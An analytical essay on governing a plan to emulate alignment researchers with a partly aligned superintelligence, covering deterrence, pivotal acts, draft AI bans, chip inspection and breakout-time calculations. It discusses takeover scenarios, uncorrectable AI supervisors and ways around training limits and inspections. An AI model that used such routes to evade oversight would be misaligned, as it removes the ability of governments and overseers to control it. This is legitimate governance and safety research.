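Governments might also attack the developer before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence between major powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already threaten each other's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason not to start a project that others find threatening. The paper contrasts MAIM with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence and with a single group melting all GPUs. It says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

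*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this kind of deterrence as a possible default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with tampering that spoils an AI model, and escalate in extreme cases to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. A state might do this because it fears that a rival will gain a strategic advantage or build an AI nobody can control.

The emulation plan gives other states both reasons, because its developer admits to having solved only part of alignment and intends to be the only one with a superintelligence. Those states would find it hard to verify a promise to use the AI only for brain scanning. If the developer also plans to disable everyone else's hardware, rival governments have a strong reason to strike first.

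Saboteurs would also have several obvious targets, including tens of thousands of microscopes and a very large data centre that might have to run for decades. An attack on the data centre at any point could destroy the emulated researchers and their work, unless the developer keeps copies elsewhere.

Using the superintelligence to defend the site would give it another task, and defending against all the major powers requires almost the same abilities as attacking them. The developer could also hide the project until the AI is ready. That might work if the AI has nanotechnology and needs only weeks, but a hidden project that a rival discovers halfway through looks worse than an open one.

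Deterrence could also provide some of the restraint the plan needs, since states that fear sabotage may keep their AI projects small. But it would hold back the first superintelligence as well. If deterrence works, nobody gets the AI that was supposed to make emulation possible, and the extra time goes to ordinary researchers. A state could exempt an AI that builds brain scanners, but only if its rivals agreed, so the developer would need something close to a treaty before it started.

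### Whether anything weaker would be enough

Yudkowsky thinks the gentler options fail because they don't stop the next AI project. One example he gives is using GPT-4 to improve public debate with scientifically sound arguments on Twitter. He agrees this would be pleasant, but says it wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky concludes that there are "no pivotal weak acts". Preventing every other group from building AGI takes a great deal of power. If people could do it without advanced AI, they could do it now. They can't, because their opponents are roughly as strong as they are and don't want to be stopped. So they need an AI that can do what people cannot, and no such AI is safe merely because it is weak. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

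In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts most of this but sees the danger as a reason to share the job among many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it, an approach he calls a "pivotal process". He thinks this would be safer than one company imposing the whole system, because the change would happen piece by piece and nobody would have to fear a sudden attack.

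Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He suggested that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

Other commenters argued that a detector for rogue AI would have to process a lot of varied data and receive frequent updates, so it would probably be complex enough for a superhuman hacker to break into. A commenter with detailed knowledge of hardware security replied that engineers can make machines effectively impossible to hack by using fixed code, very limited inputs and several computers that check one another. But such machines are suited to simple, stable jobs, and nobody in the discussion could say exactly what a detector should look for. The same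 commenter thought that an electromagnetic pulse emitter might in practice be a kind of missile. If the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia, an American system would be firing on another country, perhaps because of a false alarm.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing out the work doesn't remove the coercion. But a coalition of governments differs from a single company even when both use force, because other people already recognise some of its authority and can hold parts of it to account. His argument is also weak where it infers that people can't stop AI without a more powerful AI from the fact that they haven't stopped it so far. Governments may have failed to act because they aren't convinced of the danger, and a demonstration could convince them.

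A commenter on Critch's earlier essay identified this as the main disagreement. People who favour drastic acts by a single group generally don't expect to persuade the United Nations or anyone else with authority. Telling them that humanity should handle the problem doesn't help, because that isn't a plan. Another commenter described a trade-off in which a group with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa. A shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change officials' priorities without making them wiser, which helps groups that have already prepared a solution and met the right people.

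On that view, the developer should put much of its effort into politics before its AI is ready. An agreement that holds for even a year would cover most of the time it takes to build the first emulation, and the developer would have to ask less of the AI.

### Power in a few hands

If the restraint succeeds, the people who control the developer will hold power that nobody can match, even if their motives are good and they never use the AI for anything outside the plan. They will have the only superintelligence, the only emulations, and perhaps most of the world's advanced computers.

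Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would be worse than an ordinary bad government. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this is possible under a singleton, because it has no neighbours. A bad singleton might also last forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop every challenge from within. Bostrom still thinks a good singleton could have great benefits, since it could prevent arms races and solve other problems that independent states may be unable to solve.

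Goertzel considers whether the Nanny's builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they have a reason not to, because other people would suspect it and might capture and torture the builders to get the password. This is a weak deterrent, since the AI could guard its builders. He also suggests developing the AI through an open, international and democratic process. This addresses the problem more directly, but it would be slower and would show potential rivals how to build a similar system.

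Defenders of drastic action also reply that ending the danger can be separated from deciding the future. The developer would stop the race first, much as a fire brigade puts out a fire before anyone is consulted about redesigning the building. It would then pass the larger decisions to a process that allows people's moral views to keep improving. Fixing today's morals permanently could be a mistake, as it would have been for the Romans.

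A fire brigade answers to a city that can dismiss it, and it gives the building back, but nobody could force this developer to do the same. The emulation plan makes abuse somewhat less likely if the AI really will accept only the one order, because its owners can't easily redirect it. But that safeguard works only if the owners can't change the AI, which would also prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

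### Time pressure inside the winning group

Even without rivals, the emulated researchers may not have as much time as they need. In Cederborg's scenario about Dave, internal time pressure still forces people to choose a more powerful AI's goal in a hurry.

They have several safeguards, but these can still fail to catch the flaw in one of the proposed goals. Dave designs his AI not to discuss which goal people should choose, so that it can't accidentally influence them, but this also prevents it from warning them about the flaw. They also add a "last judge", an idealised version of a human mind that can veto the final choice. This mind turns out to be very anxious and reluctant to object to a future in which nobody suffers and almost everyone seems happy, so it doesn't veto the flawed goal, even though that goal leads to humanity's gradual extinction.

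The emulation plan could face similar pressure to hurry, for sensible reasons. Millions of people would die each year of diseases that a less restricted AI might cure. The emulations would cost billions of dollars a year to run and produce nothing that voters or investors could use. If the halt depended on an AI supervisor, some people would want to replace it before it made a mistake.

If the emulated researchers ran at 10,000 times human speed, they could finish before any political pressure built up. At five times human speed, a century of work would take 20 years, and the people who had agreed to wait would probably have left office by then. The researchers could also decide for themselves that they had done enough, especially if they were tired of the problem or eager to leave the computer.

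### What emulation adds to the restraint

Tying the halt to emulation gives it a purpose that people can examine. Goertzel's Nanny would hand over control after 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. If researchers solved the problem after 20 years, everyone would wait another 180. If they hadn't solved it after 200, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a Nanny that prevents superintelligence forever instead of delaying it.

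A halt for the sake of emulation could end when the researchers produced a solution that others had checked, or on a fixed date if they failed. Governments might find it easier to accept a restriction tied to a definite task. They could also judge whether the work was progressing, and refuse to extend the halt if it wasn't.

The emulated people could eventually help with enforcement too. Thousands of fast copies of capable people could follow AI projects around the world and intervene only where one was becoming dangerous, which would be far less destructive than burning every GPU. This would require more computers and take some copies away from alignment research. It would also give the emulations power over everyone else. One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is an upload that becomes superintelligent through enhancement and takes over the world.

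The drawback is that the restraint has to last longer than it would if the first superintelligence solved alignment directly, and each additional year is another chance for the supervisor to fail. If an AI supervisor has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the cumulative risk is 19% over the 21 years needed for a century of research at five times human speed, and 87% over Goertzel's 200 years.

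The right way to restrain other AI therefore depends on how fast the emulations run. If they run at 10,000 times human speed and the AI can build them within weeks, temporarily shutting down rival data centres might be enough, in which case the developer would not need a permanent supervisor. At five times human speed, disabling rivals' hardware once would not hold them back for long enough. The developer would have to rely on a supervisor that it can't easily correct, or on governments to maintain a ban for about two decades while allowing emulation research to continue.

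## Writing a ban on AI that permits emulation

To ban other AI while letting emulation research continue, governments have to define which systems the ban covers. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have published several drafts, and most define AI broadly enough to include an emulated person. Whether that person could legally exist then depends on details that the drafters mostly wrote with language models in mind.

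### How existing texts would treat an emulation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the most detailed draft of a ban on AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. It defines AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning" or action in the physical, social or digital world. This definition covers an emulated researcher, who does all of these things.

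They concede that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. But if the ban covered only machine learning, researchers might invent methods outside the ban and make rapid progress with them. Brain emulation would be an obvious candidate.

An emulation that counts as AI isn't automatically illegal, because the draft's main limits apply to training. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of calculations), about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring. The draft defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as the strengths of its connections, through gradient-based methods or other kinds of search or learning. Copying a scanned brain into a computer doesn't optimise its parameters, which were already set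 during the person's life, so the emulation could start work without a training run.

The difficulty is that the emulation changes the strengths of some synapses each time it forms a memory, and a strict regulator could call that a learning method that optimises parameters. On djbinder's figures, an efficient program would perform between 2.8 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second of brain time, so the emulation would pass the 10²⁴ limit after between 8 and 41 days of experience. A lenient regulator could reply that a brain forming memories isn't optimising anything for its developer. The definition allows both readings, but the emulation plan works only under the lenient one.

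The same draft restricts research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence. It permits research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and brain mapping could qualify at first. But the notes list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that governments might restrict later, if work in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments would have good reason to restrict brain mapping if it began to reveal how the cortex learns. An emulation project could therefore start legally and then be restricted because of its own progress.

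Another restriction covers designing faster or more efficient AI chips. The term can include hardware built for another purpose if people could repurpose it for AI. Emulations need specialised machines to run much faster than five times human speed, and a regulator might well forbid engineers to design those machines.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves even less room for emulation. One part of its six-part definition of AI covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". The treaty has the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it separately bans human-level AI, meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A faithful emulation of a competent adult would break that ban even if nobody had trained it. The ban also covers use, so it would prohibit running an emulation that already existed.

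The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not limit how capable an AI system may be, but its definition of one matters because drafters often borrow from earlier laws, as Scher and colleagues did from a US whistleblower bill. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An emulation would probably qualify. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would again matter whether remembering counts as training.

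The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, instead calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. This would allow emulations of ordinary ability but prohibit the first superintelligence, which makes the emulation plan circular. The emulated researchers are supposed to find the solution that scientists could agree on, but the developer needs a superintelligence to emulate them.

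*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of a bill by two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would include an emulation of any capable adult. When they introduced the bill in September 2026, they had dropped the word "match". According to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An emulation running at ordinary speed would probably be legal under the later wording, at least until somebody made it faster or more intelligent.

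### What was in force at the end of 2026

No binding international agreement limited how powerful an AI anyone could build. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the American bill was still in committee in both chambers. Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system.

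The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and that at least one of them wants a pause and a ban to be the party's first priority. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They will also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

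Some proposals would restrict emulation by accident. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in November, mostly because voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Fifty emulations need about a million H100-equivalents, so limits on data centres would restrict emulation as well as language models.

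Diplomacy had produced even less. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they left this out of their written statements, and that Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". In Geneva, countries extended UN talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes a campaigner complaining that states had agreed only to talk for the fourteenth year. Countries would be unlikely to agree any faster on a treaty that also had to define an emulated person.

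Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek edition of a *Foreign Affairs* article on slowing the AI race, he proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Such a body could at least agree in advance on what counts as an emulation. Others want to go further at once, including Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty and called for a ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

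The delay has one advantage for drafters. No company sells emulations yet, so none has a product to protect when they choose the wording.

### How a ban could create a market for emulations

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) tell a story about a ban that overlooked emulation. They are mainly concerned with the moral treatment of digital minds, but the story also shows how companies might respond to a poorly defined ban.

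In the late 2030s, AI causes a series of disasters, including cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and drone wars that kill large numbers of civilians. Governments ban all models more advanced than GPT-7, the leading system of 2030. Companies keep improving models of that size, which become indispensable but still can't do the most important scientific research. By 2080, decades of progress in brain imaging have made emulation the most promising route to human-level AI. Emulation research is legal because it involves no model more advanced than GPT-7 on the relevant benchmarks.

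OpenMind, technically a non-profit, has emulated flies, mice and monkeys. It then scans the brains of thousands of high-achieving volunteers and builds Emma, setting her initial parameters to the averages of those brains. At first she can't think coherently, so the company adjusts her wiring and settings by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity. It then tests and corrects her for about ten million more subjective years, which take just under two calendar years. After that, customers can hire her through a monitored interface. Later OpenMind makes her generally available, with a huge backlog of orders and special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

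The ban creates this market by removing Emma's competitors. djbinder expects emulations to cost more than purpose-built AI, but under the ban a customer who needs work beyond GPT-7's abilities can't legally buy a better model. Bradley and Saad add that emulations would cost far more to develop than to run, so their makers would have a strong reason to sell as many copies as possible.

In the story, the loophole has produced Emma, a new kind of AI made from human parts and shaped by optimisation, not a copy of any one person. Uploading a particular person remains far beyond the available technology, so the alignment researchers the plan needs still couldn't be emulated. A ban meant to gain time for emulated researchers could lead to the creation of their most dangerous rival.

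Scher and colleagues' definition would probably have covered her, since trial and error is a form of search and her makers used it to optimise her parameters. If a regulator counted all the brain activity in those ten million years of testing, the total would be at least 9 × 10³¹ operations on djbinder's figures, around 90 million times the limit. OpenMind avoided the ban in the story because that ban depends on the size and benchmark scores of models.

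The same arithmetic suggests that nobody could make Emma soon. At today's prices, a year of emulated thought costs about $70 million even at five times human speed, so ten million years would cost $700 trillion. Computing would have to become vastly cheaper before a company could afford so much trial and error. Cruder shortcuts, such as training a small network to imitate an emulation, would tempt companies much earlier.

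### Four ways to define the exemption

Drafters could try to exempt emulation by its purpose. The international protocol on blinding lasers also relies on purpose, banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues point out that such wording doesn't stop anyone from making the forbidden thing by accident. A company could also describe nearly any brain-inspired product as a step towards emulation. Four other approaches depend on the system itself or on who has approved it.

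The law could define emulation by its origin and exempt software that reproduces a scan of one particular person's brain. This fits the meaning of emulation most closely and would exclude Emma. But existing law offers little to build on. A proposed US act published by GovInfo defines "neural data" as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, whereas a scan of preserved tissue records structure after the activity has stopped. The law would also need a standard of accuracy, because if engineers delete enough weak synapses to save memory, the result is no longer a copy of that person.

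The law could base the exemption on how a system was made, exempting those that nobody has trained. Taken literally, this would exclude every realistic emulation, because researchers would have to fit the rules for simulated neurons to laboratory data, probably with machine learning. A better version would let them adjust the software to match measurements of real neurons, but not to improve its performance on tasks. Adjustments that make the software answer questions as the scanned person did would be hard to classify, because they might correct an error in the copy or only hide it by imitating the person's answers.

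The law could exempt emulations that are no more capable than humans, but "capable" is ambiguous when an emulation runs faster than a human brain. At five times human speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in about ten weeks. No human could keep up, even though the emulation could understand only what the original person could. A limit on ability per calendar hour would forbid the speed advantage that the plan depends on, while a limit on ability per hour of experience would permit thousands of copies of a person who thinks 10,000 times as fast as everyone else.

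The law could ban all such systems by default and let an authority license individual projects. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the draft agreement, describes a model in which a technical body may authorise certain specialised training runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Any run above the monitoring threshold also needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A licence can set conditions that a definition can't, such as what the emulations may work on. The weakness of licensing is that it depends entirely on the judgement and independence of the people who grant the licences.

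The table applies the four tests to the hardest cases. "Exempt" means that the test would permit the system despite the ban.

| Case | Origin: a scan of one person | Process: no training for ability | Capability: no more than human | Licence: approved case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation that cannot learn | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Easy to approve for experiments |
| Composite of many brains, such as Emma | Banned | Banned if tuned by trial and error | Exempt until she surpasses humans | Could be refused |
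| Small network trained to imitate an emulation | Banned, if the law requires the same inner workings | Banned | Exempt | Could be refused |
| Emulation edited to be cleverer | Exempt, unless the law limits changes | Depends on how the engineers found the edits | Banned once it surpasses humans | Could require approval for each edit |
| Neuromorphic AI | Banned | Unclear, if it learns only by the brain's own rules | Exempt until it surpasses humans | Could be refused |
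| AI tools that trace neurons | Banned, without a separate rule for tools | Banned | Exempt | Easy to approve |
| Emulated staff who research AI | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt at ordinary speed | Could limit what they study |
| The first superintelligence | Banned | Banned | Banned | The only route, if the treaty allows it |

### Where the tests fail

Emulations that cannot learn are the easiest to permit but the least useful to the plan. A strict limit on training might encourage companies to make them, because an emulation whose synapses never change can't break a rule about optimising parameters. A company could start each copy from the same well-rested state, sell a few minutes of its work and then reset it. That might be enough for some office jobs, but not for alignment research.

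Editing is hard to regulate because normal experience also changes a brain. After twenty years of work, an emulated researcher would differ greatly from the original scan even if nobody had edited the emulation. A regulator therefore couldn't detect illegal enhancement just by measuring how far the emulation had drifted. The operator would have to record every change made from outside, and engineers would have to justify each one as a repair. Even honest repairs could add up to an enhancement. If engineers corrected a scanning error that had weakened someone's memory, the person might then remember more than before the scan, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the engineers must undo the improvement.

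The process rule alone would leave a loophole for neuromorphic AI. Suppose the law states that an emulation's memories don't count as training because they result from the brain's own learning rules. A company could then build a blank artificial cortex with the same rules, let it learn from the whole internet, and claim the same protection, even though it had effectively trained a new AI. The exception for learning must therefore cover only systems that began as a scan of a particular person.

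Developers might train a small network to imitate an emulation while staying within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because matching the brain's abilities may take far less computing than simulating its biology. The result could be a human-level AI that needs far less computing to run than the emulation. Scher and colleagues' draft could still cover such a network through its research rules, which apply to methods that dramatically reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI. This is a good reason to mention imitation explicitly in the text, since otherwise the first emulation would also serve as training data for such an AI.

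The AI tools that trace neurons look harmless, and banning them would stop emulation. Scher and colleagues' draft permits AI for specific applications and requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP. However, tracing is only part of the project, and an AI that could do the rest without help would be close to the general AI that the ban is meant to prevent. The estimate by djbinder that building the first emulation would take about a year assumes that sort of AI, so it doesn't apply under a strict ban, and the work might take decades.

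Any rule based only on what a system is has a gap, because a perfect copy of a leading AI researcher would pass the tests of origin, process and capability and could then design a more powerful AI. The law therefore has to restrict the research as well, whoever does it. But the plan's own researchers need to study general AI to align it, and Scher and colleagues' draft would treat much of that work as restricted. Under the draft, a technical body can classify a topic as controlled, so that researchers may pursue it under monitoring, or as prohibited. The fifty emulated researchers would need their topics classified as controlled, and probably an agreement that their results stay inside the facility until someone has checked them.

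No single test handles all these cases well. The most defensible wording would probably exempt only a scan of one consenting person. It would let engineers calibrate the copy against that person's tissue but not tune it for ability, and it would require a licence covering how fast the copy runs, how many copies are made and what work they do. If a capability test then showed an emulation suddenly outperforming the person it came from, inspectors could look for an illegal edit. The licensing body would carry a heavy burden, but it would face narrower questions than a body that had to decide from scratch what counts as dangerous AI.

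### An exemption for the first superintelligence

The hardest clause to write concerns the AI that makes emulation possible. A licence to run an emulation doesn't permit anyone to build a superintelligence. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each member state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". The technical body can't waive that promise, and changing it would take an amendment that both the United States and China accept. Under the American bill, the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

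Miotti's treaty comes closest to providing a way to permit emulation. Under it, states would negotiate the creation of an international agency to study highly powerful AI and learn how to control it. The agency could lift the limit on computing if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The developer in the emulation plan has no such evidence, because it has solved only part of alignment. To permit the plan, the agency would have to accept a lower standard, perhaps evidence that the AI will carry out one bounded job and then allow people to switch it off.

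The exemption would also have to authorise the project governments most fear if they agree on the ban before anyone has built a superintelligence, while a ban agreed afterwards would have to let one developer keep what everyone else must give up. Nuclear law offers a precedent for this unequal treatment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids other members to acquire the weapons. In return, the others get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons anyway, and they think even one unauthorised superintelligence would be too many.

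A similar bargain for the emulation plan might specify one AI, one job and a shutdown date, and transfer control from the developer to an international agency. Excluded countries would want something in return, but sharing the emulation technology could spread the neuromorphic AI that the ban forbids. Governments could instead share the emulated researchers' findings and let each country nominate some of the people to be scanned.

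Governments could also leave superintelligence out of the plan and fund human scientists to develop emulation with narrow AI tools. The exemption would then cover only brain scans and emulated people, which would be far easier to defend to a rival. Max Schons's rough guess is that the first emulated researcher would start work in the late 2040s. Governments would have to keep the ban in place until then, which would also give ordinary alignment researchers those years to work.

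## Enforcing the ban while emulation goes on

A ban that exempts emulation allows someone to own thousands of AI chips, provided the chips only run emulated people. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips do nothing else. Scher and colleagues describe in detail how inspectors could check an ordinary ban, but they don't discuss emulation sites. The claims below about those sites are therefore inferences from their rules and the hardware estimates above.

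### How inspectors would check an ordinary ban

The draft limits training to 10²² operations without approval and 10²⁴ with it. Nobody could check these limits from outside a building, so owners must also keep any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility they have declared to the coalition's technical body. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

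Countries have 120 days to find and register their larger clusters. After that they update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Finding existing chips is harder. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

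At a declared site, inspectors can install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator reports what the chips are working on, and inspectors can rerun some of the work to check. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described research on these methods as being at an early stage. They cited a 2024 estimate that chips able to report securely on their own use were two to five years away, and knew of no significant progress since. MIRI's 2026 summary puts early research on verification in the first stage of its path to a treaty, and joint American and Chinese tests of the methods in a later stage. A ban that began now would depend on people checking data centres in person.

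Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number to monitor. The draft also gives whistleblowers legal protection and asylum.

Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country has 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, has to approve each visit unanimously, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The two governments would also keep watching each other through their intelligence services.

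### How far an emulation exceeds the cluster limit

One emulation needs between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, mostly to hold its synapses in memory. That is 625 to 2,500 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster. Every emulation would therefore have to run at a declared site, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding an undeclared site that large.

How much allowing emulation weakens the ban depends on what else the ban allows. The draft lets existing data centres keep running existing AI models under inspection, and the largest have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Adding an emulation site with 20,000 H100-equivalents gives inspectors one more large building to watch and a new kind of work to recognise.

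Scher and colleagues also consider a stricter ban that would dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that decided to break the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Emulation would rule out this option. A century of thought at five times human speed takes 20 years, and AI chips typically last only a few, so governments would have to keep the factories as well as the data centre. Exempting emulation would therefore weaken the permissive ban only slightly, but the strict one severely.

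### How quickly the chips could break the training limit

Breakout time is how long a party would need to build a banned technology once it decided to break the rules. For Scher and colleagues, that technology is superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to build. It is easier to calculate how long an emulation's chips would need to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a format common in AI. Training never uses all of that capacity, so assume 40%. For 20,000 chips:

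10²⁴ ÷ (20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 126,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

The table applies the same method to other sites. It includes 10²⁵ operations because, according to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than that. The rows marked "no matrix units" describe a possible safeguard.

| Hardware | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the unmonitored limit | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
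| 20,000 H100s, one emulation | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 15 days |
| 20,000 chips with no matrix units | 5 hours | 22 days | 7 months |
| 1 million H100s, fifty emulations | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1 million chips with no matrix units | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 4 days |

The time in the first row is longer than the draft's figure of two years because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. On their assumptions, one emulation's chips would reach the limit in about 14 hours. The times for a million chips are too short, since engineers would struggle to keep that many chips busy on one job.

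An illegal run could finish in 35 hours, but the treaty gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Only inspectors already in the building, with the authority to switch off the chips, could act in time.

Crossing the limit would still fall far short of building a superintelligence. The draft deliberately sets the limit low, and developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. A team breaking the ban would also need data, working software and experienced staff. But as methods improve, new models trained at the limit will be more capable, so 35 hours of training could produce a much more dangerous model in 2035 than it would today.

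### Chips that suit emulation but not training

Most of an H100's speed comes from its matrix units, which are built for AI models and which emulation can't use. Its general-purpose circuits do 67 trillion operations a second. A site with 20,000 chips that had only those circuits would take about 22 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, fifteen times as long as with the matrix units, and its emulation would run just as fast.

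The 22-day delay looks like a useful safeguard because it would give a government time to make a complaint, wait for the explanation and send inspectors. The delay comes from the hardware, so it would hold even if the inspectors on site missed the start of the run.

The real delay would probably be shorter. The figure of 67 trillion is for 32-bit arithmetic, while the estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation assumes that much of the work uses 16 bits. At 16 bits the general-purpose circuits run about twice as fast, which cuts the breakout time to 11 days. The technical body could restrict the chips to 32 bits, since the draft allows limits on numerical precision. But the synapses would then need more memory, so the emulation would need nearly 30,000 chips, and that many chips could reach the limit in about 15 days. Either delay is still much better than 35 hours.

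The protection also shrinks as the number of emulations grows. Fifty emulations on one network could reach the limit in about ten hours, even without matrix units. Governments could avoid this by putting each emulation on its own network, with only slow links between them. Emulated researchers can talk to each other over a link no better than a telephone line, and only the chips that make up a single brain have to exchange signals thousands of times a second.

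Someone would also have to make chips without matrix units. Regulators would have little reason to object, because the draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, and a chip without matrix units is worse at today's AI. Disabling the units in existing chips would work only if nobody could turn them back on.

A more serious problem is that a machine designed for sparse, irregular, brain-like computing might suit neuromorphic AI very well. Removing the matrix units protects against current kinds of AI, but much less against neuromorphic AI, which is the kind that emulation research is most likely to inspire.

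Inspectors would still have to watch such a site. The draft's cluster limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 20,000 chips, each with as much memory as an H100, would have 1,250 times the permitted amount.

### Telling emulation apart from training

The draft suggests using slow networks to allow permitted work while hindering forbidden work. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train an AI than to run a finished model. If inspectors replace the fast cables with slow ones, the chips can still run existing models but can't easily train new ones.

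This may not suit emulation, because all 20,000 chips have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. If the network delayed each step by one millisecond, the emulation could run at no more than a tenth of natural speed, and a century of research would take at least a thousand years.

A limit on the amount of data might be more practical than a limit on delay, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons. Suppose each neuron fires once a second and each signal takes eight bytes. If every signal goes to one other chip, the chip sends about 0.3 gigabits a second. But a neuron has around 2,000 outgoing connections, and if each led to a different chip, the chip would send about 550 gigabits a second. The draft treats machines joined by more than 25 gigabits a second as a single cluster, and that threshold falls between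 the two estimates. Engineers would need to find out how well they can group connected neurons on the same chip before anyone could say whether a data limit would stop training without stopping the emulation.

Inspectors could check declared work by rerunning part of it. They would save the state of an emulation, let it run for a second of brain time, and check that the same software produces the same result from that state. However, computers that add the same numbers in a different order can round them slightly differently, and in a network as sensitive as a brain, those differences might grow until the two runs no longer matched. The operator would have to write the software to give identical results each time, which would probably make it slower. Rerunning would also require inspectors to handle a copy of somebody's mind.

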